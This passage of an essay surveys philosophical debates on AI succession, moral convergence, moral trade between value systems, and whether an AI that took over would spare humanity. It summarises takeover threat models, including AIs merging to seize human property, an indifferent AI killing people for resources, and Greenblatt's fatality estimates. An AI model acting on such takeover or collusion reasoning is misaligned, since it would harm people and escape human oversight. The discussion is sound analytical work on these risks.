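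Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs could be good successors and gives a deliberately implausible example in which researchers simulate the Earth and keep restarting evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They then show its members the real world and give them control. These people wouldn't be trying to serve us, but they would have a history like ours and might have developed love, curiosity and boredom for similar reasons.

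He also considers choosing a successor by a version of the golden rule. The researchers would hand over control only to a civilisation that would do the same for others in its position. If many civilisations followed this rule, each would have a chance of receiving help from another. We might ourselves be in a simulation that tests whether we would follow it. Critics replied that predicting how simulated aliens would behave might be as hard as aligning an AI.

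In the discussion that followed, Christiano argued that an AI's preferences matter far more than its own experience, because its preferences would shape everything else. An AI might create conscious beings for some unrelated purpose, but it probably wouldn't produce much good experience by accident. This is a strong reply to the idea that a conscious singleton would automatically make the future worthwhile.

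*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that pessimism often rests on a stereotype of AI as a paperclip maximiser, or as having random preferences unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to align it. Developers train today's language models on human writing, and tests have found recognisable, though not always consistent, preferences in them. Yudkowsky's argument would apply much less to an AI that inherited most of our values. However, a model can learn to describe sympathy accurately without acting on it, so we can't infer from its training data alone what it would do with a galaxy.

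Hanson thinks AIs deserve to be treated as our descendants. In essays on his blog, he argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Given enough time, our biological descendants would also become strange to us and compete with us. Medieval Europeans would have disliked many modern values, but few people today think they should have stopped those values from developing.

Hanson's argument is strong against anyone who wants the future to keep exactly today's values, but weaker against Yudkowsky, who accepts enormous change as long as it follows from standards we would recognise. Their disagreement depends on whether ordinary cultural change preserves something that replacement by AI would lose. There is less to protect if competition will eventually wear away our values whoever is in charge, as Hanson tends to expect.

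Others welcome succession by AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that we should prepare for this instead of resisting it. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Google's co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans.

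Yudkowsky objects to AIs' goals rather than to their being made of silicon, so the charge of speciesism does not fit his objection. We could judge machines by their goals without prejudice against their bodies, as we do with people. Even a wonderful successor would not justify killing the people already here, but an AI could avoid that objection by letting humanity live on, or by taking over only after people had freely chosen to have no more children.

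### Whether advanced minds would agree on what is good

The identity of the singleton would matter much less if all sufficiently capable minds reached the same moral conclusions. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people who knew all the relevant facts, reflected carefully and were not subject to distorting influences would largely agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to work out what was best and do it.

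For this hope to extend to an alien AI, there must be moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, the AI must discover them, and it must act on them. If someone gave each condition a 50% chance, given the previous ones, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent, challenges the last condition.

Moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths, disagree about whether moral beliefs always motivate. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe that something is right and still not care, as when people agree they should give more to charity but don't. If they are right, a singleton could know that paperclips were worthless and keep making them. Internalists think that moral belief always brings at least some motivation. If they are right, an AI that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to avoid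 learning the moral truth. Forethought makes both points about people and adds that the correct morality might seem so strange that few would want to follow it.

If there are no independent moral truths, whether people's moral views converge depends on where they start and how they think. Two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both wanted to maximise happiness might disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best. With advanced technology, each could pursue the exact experience they favoured, even if the other considered it nearly worthless.

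Past agreement is weak evidence of future agreement because people often have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church stopped endorsing polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. We also judge moral progress by modern values, so we should expect history to seem to have moved towards them.

Even a modest belief in convergence can greatly raise the expected value of a singleton's future. If a singleton had a 10% chance of discovering the right morality and then achieving half of the best feasible value, the expected value of its future would be 5% of the best feasible value, even if it was otherwise worth nothing. That equals the low end of MacAskill's estimate for a future without an AI takeover. Anyone who accepts both figures needs some other reason to prefer human control, such as the rights of people alive today or the danger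 that a singleton would cause great suffering.

### Applying the fragility argument to other people

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if small differences in values make an AI's future worthless to us, as Yudkowsky's view implies, the same should be true of small differences between people. Someone who believed that value is extremely fragile would have reason to fear a future shaped by even a kind neighbour's values. The argument even applies to one person over time, since you might reach different values depending on which books you read first.

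Those who think value is fragile can reply that humans share the same basic brain design and that careful thought would remove many of their disagreements. But if value is that fragile, people would have to agree almost exactly. If rough agreement is enough, some AIs that are only roughly like us might be acceptable too.

The earlier calculation suggests a partial solution. A 60–40 split between pleasure and novelty lost only 2% of the value, while leaving out novelty lost all of it. If people mostly differ in how they weight shared values, while an alien AI lacks some of them completely, the fragility of value could be an argument against the AI but not against the neighbour.

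This doesn't work for every human disagreement. A person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks friendship matters in itself disagree about which things matter, not just how much. A singleton that perfectly served either of them might be a catastrophe for the other. Carlsmith's argument therefore counts against giving control of everything to any one person's values, as well as to an alien AI's. The person or the AI might be less dangerous if their values included respect for what others wanted, because that would limit how far they pushed their own ideal.

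### Minds that could benefit more than people

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds could get far more wellbeing from the same resources than people can. They might need less energy, think faster, copy themselves using few resources, or feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Digital technology could thus create a real version of the "utility monster", a being Nozick imagined as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing.

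Suppose a digital mind needs a tenth of the resources a person needs and runs 1,000 times as fast. The same resources would support 10,000 times as much subjective life. If each moment were also ten times as good, the total wellbeing would be 100,000 times as great. For someone who judges outcomes only by total wellbeing, keeping the universe for biological humans would waste 99.999% of the wellbeing it could support.

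A singleton that replaced humanity with such minds might therefore produce a much better future than people would by following ordinary human preferences. Shulman and Bostrom look for arrangements in which both humans and these minds could do well, and they don't recommend sacrificing humanity.

Their conclusion follows most easily if total wellbeing is what matters. Someone who thinks each individual has an equal claim to resources could reject it, as could someone who believes we have special duties to people who already exist. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism doesn't take the separateness of persons seriously, because it lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss as if both belonged to the same life.

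Even on a purely utilitarian view, a singleton would be good only if it made minds like these and gave them good lives. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips might create no such minds, or might create billions as workers and ignore how they felt. A mind that can feel far more pleasure than a person might also be able to feel far more pain, so the same technology could make the worst outcomes much worse.

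## How much influence human values could keep

Human values could also have some influence over a dominant entity without controlling it. How much would depend on which entity became dominant and whether it had any reason to consider anyone else.

### Four possible outcomes

If a human group controls the entity, all of the group's values survive, including its prejudices, because its AI systems obey orders. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes how a group could gain this control without a coup. Whoever builds superintelligent AI has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI labour then grew to more than 99% of the economy, that board might become something like a world government.

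Other people's values would survive only if the group cared about them or needed their cooperation. Its members might not be generous, even though their own comfort would take almost none of their resources. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that billionaires today have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit. A ruler might want ever more galaxies to collect, or ever more shrines to himself.

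Human values could instead enter a merger through an AI that people had aligned with their goals. The successor's goals would then include the values of whoever that AI had served, with a weight set by bargaining. People could no longer correct the successor after the merger, so any mistake about what they wanted would stay in its goals. The AI could reduce this risk by bargaining for what people would want if they were wiser, rather than what they want now. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this idea in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humanity could one day build such an AI, but not with today's training methods.

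If an indifferent AI takes over, nobody's values guide it. It might still produce some things people value, because almost any large project requires knowledge and engineering, and these may be good in themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would produce much value, since an AI that pursues knowledge only as a means would pursue far less of it than one that values it for its own sake. Similarly, someone who buys books only to be well-read will own far fewer than a collector who wants as many as possible. Anything that is good only because people enjoy it would require people to survive, so the AI would have to care about them slightly or have some other reason to keep them alive.

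If competition continues, human values survive as long as people keep property or power of their own. The values of patient owners might gain influence, since people who care as much about the distant future as about today save more. But patient owners may be selfish or follow a misguided ideology, just as they may be altruistic. If AIs did all the work, people would have to live on what they owned, and their influence would last only as long as stronger parties respected their ownership.

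### What a small share is worth

Human values might get only a small part of the universe in any of these outcomes. Suppose there are 10<sup>22</sup> star systems to divide and human values get 1% of them, or 10<sup>20</sup>. If value rises in proportion to resources, 1% of the universe gives 1% of the possible value. If value rises with the logarithm of resources, the same share gives

log 10<sup>20</sup> / log 10<sup>22</sup> = 20/22 ≈ 91%.

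The table adds a third kind of value, which has an upper limit and gets halfway there with a single star system.

| Share of the universe | Value in proportion to resources | Value rising with the logarithm | Value with an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| One billionth | 0.0000001% | 59% | Almost 100% |
| One star system | 10<sup>−20</sup>% | 0% | 50% |

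The logarithmic figures depend on the unit. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so counting in star systems gives a single system a value of zero. In units ten billion times smaller, one system would score 10/32, or 31%, and the 1% share would score 94%.

Wishes for health, safety, friends and a beautiful planet can mostly be satisfied with few resources. A wish to create as many happy lives as possible is different, because its fulfilment rises in proportion to resources. So people who expect humanity to get a tiny share disagree about how bad that would be. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that losing all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. But Shulman, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), thinks most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed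 than about who controls the cosmos.

Soares replied that people who say this would probably change their minds on reflection. Forethought's argument about wealth gives this some support. Once people had satisfied their everyday wishes, they would spend extra resources on the desires that were hardest to satisfy. Someone who would be content with one planet today might want a thousand galaxies after owning a hundred.

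### When trade gives each side nearly everything

Two groups can both do very well if one group's values are easy to satisfy and the other's aren't. In the main example from *Convergence and Compromise*, most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority gets the Milky Way, which gives it all the room it wants. The minority gets every other reachable galaxy, so it gives up only about one in 20 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this kind of deal moral trade.

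Groups can also gain from trade because they want different things. Some might want planets they can live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. One group might want resources in our own solar system, or want them soon, while another doesn't mind where or when it gets them. Reliable AI-enforced contracts could make such deals possible between groups that don't trust each other.

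Trade is much less useful when the value each group gets rises in proportion to the resources it has. If two such groups split the universe equally, each gets 50% of what it wants, and neither can give up a galaxy without losing something. They could do better only if the same resources served both. Suppose one group wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, and each considers a society of blissful, wise beings 90% as good as one designed only for what it wants. Both groups would then prefer to use the whole universe for this society rather than split it.

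Similar values can make trade harder. If two groups both care about worship but worship different gods, there may be no activity that satisfies both groups. Each might trade more easily with a group that cares mainly about nature. Human groups with closely related ideals could therefore gain less from trading with one another than with an AI with completely different goals.

The timing of a deal would also matter. People who negotiated before they became rich might accept a deal that met their everyday wishes and left most of the universe to others. If they waited until they were rich, their remaining desires would be much harder to satisfy. An early deal might therefore leave more for groups with unusual values, but the people who signed it would know less about what they were giving away.

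Forethought describes two major obstacles to moral trade, one of which is concentrated power. If one person in a thousand holds the correct moral view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has a 1% chance of including someone who holds it, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include some. A dictator might not have to trade with anyone. Majority rule can also block trade if the majority bans something it barely cares about but a minority values highly.

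The other obstacle is threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gave her some of his resources. Bob would be worse off whether he agreed or refused. If the people with the best values were also the least willing to make threats, they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

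If people carried out threats, the damage could outweigh everything gained from trade. Suppose 10% of all resources went into carrying out threats and the other 90% produced good things. If each unit of bad counted five times as much as a unit of good, the total would be 90 − 50 = 40. If it counted ten times as much, the total would be 90 − 100 = −10, worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up some other benefits, but they aren't sure that all sides would agree to a legal system that did so.

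Moral trade could also settle some disagreements about AI successors. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with those who think a great future must be radically different. These two camps might divide space as the two groups in the main example do, unless either side objected to the other's way of life existing anywhere.

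All of these deals depend on each side having something to offer. An AI that had already taken everything could satisfy human wishes with a tiny fraction of its resources, but it might have no reason to do so.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

Hanson argues that law could protect people who have nothing to offer. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree needs neighbours who obey the law and leave the retiree's property alone, even if they don't share the retiree's values or want the retiree's skills. If robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on their savings in a strange, rich world that others ran.

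His follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, explains why the robots wouldn't change the law and take everything. Most people today could gang up on a small group such as the very old, but they rarely do. Organising it would take a lot of effort, and anyone who joined in would have to worry about being targeted next.

For example, a hundred equally powerful AIs might be able to seize human property and divide it equally. If each share would increase an AI's wealth by 1%, an AI should refuse to take part when doing so would raise its own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. As humans owned a smaller share of the economy, a smaller risk would deter the AIs. Owning less could therefore make humans safer, as long as the AIs thought an attack on humans would make attacks on other AIs more likely.

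Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, examines that condition in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She describes law as a promise by a large group to side with whoever is under attack. The promise is hard to break because anyone plotting to do so must recruit a majority without being reported. Such a promise could work among AIs that felt no sympathy for anyone, but it would fail if one AI were more powerful than all the others combined. It would also be weaker if an obvious line divided humans from AIs, because the AIs could then treat an attack on humans as a one-off.

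Grace therefore suggests that people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, with no separate laws for humans. Hanson also favours integration, partly because an integrated group would hear about a plot early and could resist it. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that older generations could pay younger ones for specific kinds of loyalty. He thinks enforcing such contracts would be much easier and safer than proving that AIs and all their successors would have good values.

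Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves, and that a merged AI wouldn't have to worry that robbing humans would set a precedent. He also objects that even a comfortable retirement for humanity would waste almost all of the universe's potential. That objection is strong if value rises in proportion to resources, but much weaker if people mainly want a good life on Earth.

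Hanson's proposal depends on AIs staying separate, using law to settle their disputes, and continuing to include humans in that law. Dai's reply is decisive if the AIs merge completely, but weaker if they sign treaties and keep separate assets. Even then, they could write a new law that left humans out. If a merger became likely, people would need to get their property rights written into the successor's goals beforehand, which would require an AI that represented them or some other bargaining power.

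### Whether an indifferent AI would spare Earth

If neither law nor bargaining power protected people, an AI might still leave Earth alone, but it would need a reason beyond how little it would lose. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) compares giving up this sunlight to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but wouldn't do for that reason alone.

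How much sunlight the AI actually gave up would depend on how it built its collectors. Permanently leaving open the whole band through which Earth's sunlight passes could take up to 1% of the collecting area, about 20 million times Yudkowsky's figure. To get close to his figure, the AI would have to let light through only where Earth was at the time, or shine replacement light on the planet. If it only wanted to keep people alive, it could do so with less energy. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

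An AI that spared people would probably lose more from the delay than from leaving them sunlight. The waste heat and pollution of very fast industrial growth could make Earth uninhabitable long before a Dyson swarm was complete, so the AI would have to grow more slowly or build elsewhere first. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Greenblatt, estimates that this would probably delay expansion by less than a month and reduce the AI's long-run resources by well under a billionth. In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano similarly put the loss between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

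These estimates fit Ord's figures for the expanding universe, in which about three galaxies a year move out of reach. A month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is 25 billion stars, or about three for every person alive. To accept the delay, an AI that wanted as many stars as possible would have to value each human life more than three stars. The loss would be a tiny fraction of everything the AI could have, but valuing one person that much would take more than trivial concern.

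Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people could survive by trading with an AI. The principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries continue to exist. Suppose people could use their sunlight to make goods worth $1 to an AI, and the AI could use the same sunlight to make goods worth $1,000. The AI would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading. Similarly, horse numbers fell sharply after cars made horses less useful.

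Soares adds that an indifferent AI might have reasons to kill people, such as burning the living world for fuel or preventing humans from building a rival superintelligence. Shulman replies that the AI could assign several robot guards to each person using a tiny fraction of its resources, so it would hardly need to kill everyone to be safe. This is convincing if the AI has already won, but much less so if it is still fighting.

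The disagreement is mainly about whether an AI would care slightly about people or have some outside reason to keep them. Christiano argues that it might care, because minds seem to acquire many minor preferences. People spend money on protecting the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in, and most societies would give up far more than a trillionth of their resources for such things. For all of humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year.

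Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of care would be enough, but he thinks it would be almost as hard to create as full care. In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, he compared it to making a computer run a simple old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 occasionally. Programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison is persuasive if the AI has to understand everything that makes human life good, but weaker if it only needs some reluctance to kill its makers, which is a much simpler preference.

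An AI's simple preference for humans might not protect what people care about, however. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that people who love nature might still remove painful parasites from it if they could. An AI that liked humans might edit them to its taste. It could grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or enforce the moral views of the 2020s forever. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who say AIs might care a little often omit that such care could be worse than death.

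An AI that didn't care about people might still preserve them because someone else did. It might meet aliens who would trade for living humans or stored brain scans. Christiano also suggests that humans who had kept control of their own AIs could run simulations in which an AI believed it had defeated humanity, then reward it for sparing people. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people for that reason. If sparing them used a billionth of its resources, even a one-in-10,000 chance of a reward worth one 10,000th of those resources would be worthwhile on average, because the expected reward is ten times what the AI gives up. The argument works only if someone is able and willing to run these tests and the AI takes them seriously.

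Even an AI with some reason to spare people might not do so. Greenblatt lists several ways this could happen:

- The AI is so impatient that a month's delay matters greatly to it.
- It neglects the task because it has many more important things to do.
- It is racing other AIs and can't afford to slow down.

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. If an AI's industry doubled every ten days, a month's delay would leave it an eighth the size of a rival's that kept growing. A singleton could delay for a month without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. A merger could therefore make people safer from industrial growth while removing the protection that law might have given them.

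Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. After allowing for stronger motives, deliberate killing and deaths during the takeover, he estimates a 25% chance of human extinction and expects about half of all people to die. A commenter found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%. No experiment supports either figure, and Greenblatt calls his post low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

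### Keeping options open

Several proposals are meant to prevent anyone from permanently settling the future too early. Under the long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have both proposed, humanity would put off every irreversible project until it had worked out what was best. Waiting would lose only a very small share of the available physical resources.

The difficulty is that everyone would have to wait. An authority able to stop every early launch, perhaps for thousands of years, would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. People would also have to trust it to allow conclusions it disliked. Hanson's objection that such a pause could itself cause lock-in is hard to answer.

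Forethought suggests a more limited version for space. A new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, depend on international agreement. MacAskill thinks negotiators might add such a clause without much opposition because few governments expect anyone to reach other stars soon. The clause might be hard to enforce, though, because a country would have much more to gain from breaking the agreement once it could launch probes.

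If power were divided, more values would stay represented and each party would have to trade with others. Forethought's suggestions include buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and making AI systems refuse to help with coups. Countries outside the United States could also keep some bargaining power through chipmaking, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan all have essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain.

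This could conflict with efforts to slow AI development. A country well ahead of its rivals could pause without losing its lead, and a single international project would have no rivals, but MacAskill warns that either could become one extremely powerful entity. He prefers a lead shared by several democracies, a leading country with power spread across several companies, or a fully global project. He also thinks the leader should offer to share the benefits, because getting 80% of very large benefits is much better than an 80% chance of getting them all. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, 80% of the universe gives 99.6% of the possible value, while the gamble gives an average of 80%.

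But power tends not to stay divided on its own. One party might outgrow the rest, or several AIs might merge. To prevent this, the others would need a permanent rule against mergers and a way to enforce it. Such a rule would leave many more futures open than a dictatorship would, but it would still fix part of how the world worked.

Temporary agreements are meant to avoid this by ending automatically. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because no generation has the right to bind the next. MacAskill cites Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, as a successful example. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

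Calendar time could be a poor measure of how long an agreement lasts for AIs. If digital minds ran 1,000 times as fast as people, a 20-year agreement would last 20,000 years for them. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. At that speed, a law set to expire after 20 years of digital thought would last about a week in calendar time, which would give human voters almost no time to discuss its replacement.

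An expiry date also works only if somebody can enforce it. Intelsat's members were independent governments that could refuse to renew the deal, but nobody could make a body step down once it had reached lock-in escape velocity during its first term. The rule requiring it to step down would have to be more durable than the body. Negotiators would have to decide what happened if the parties could not agree on a renewal. If a temporary ban on claiming stars lapsed, the country most ready to launch would have a good reason to block any new agreement.
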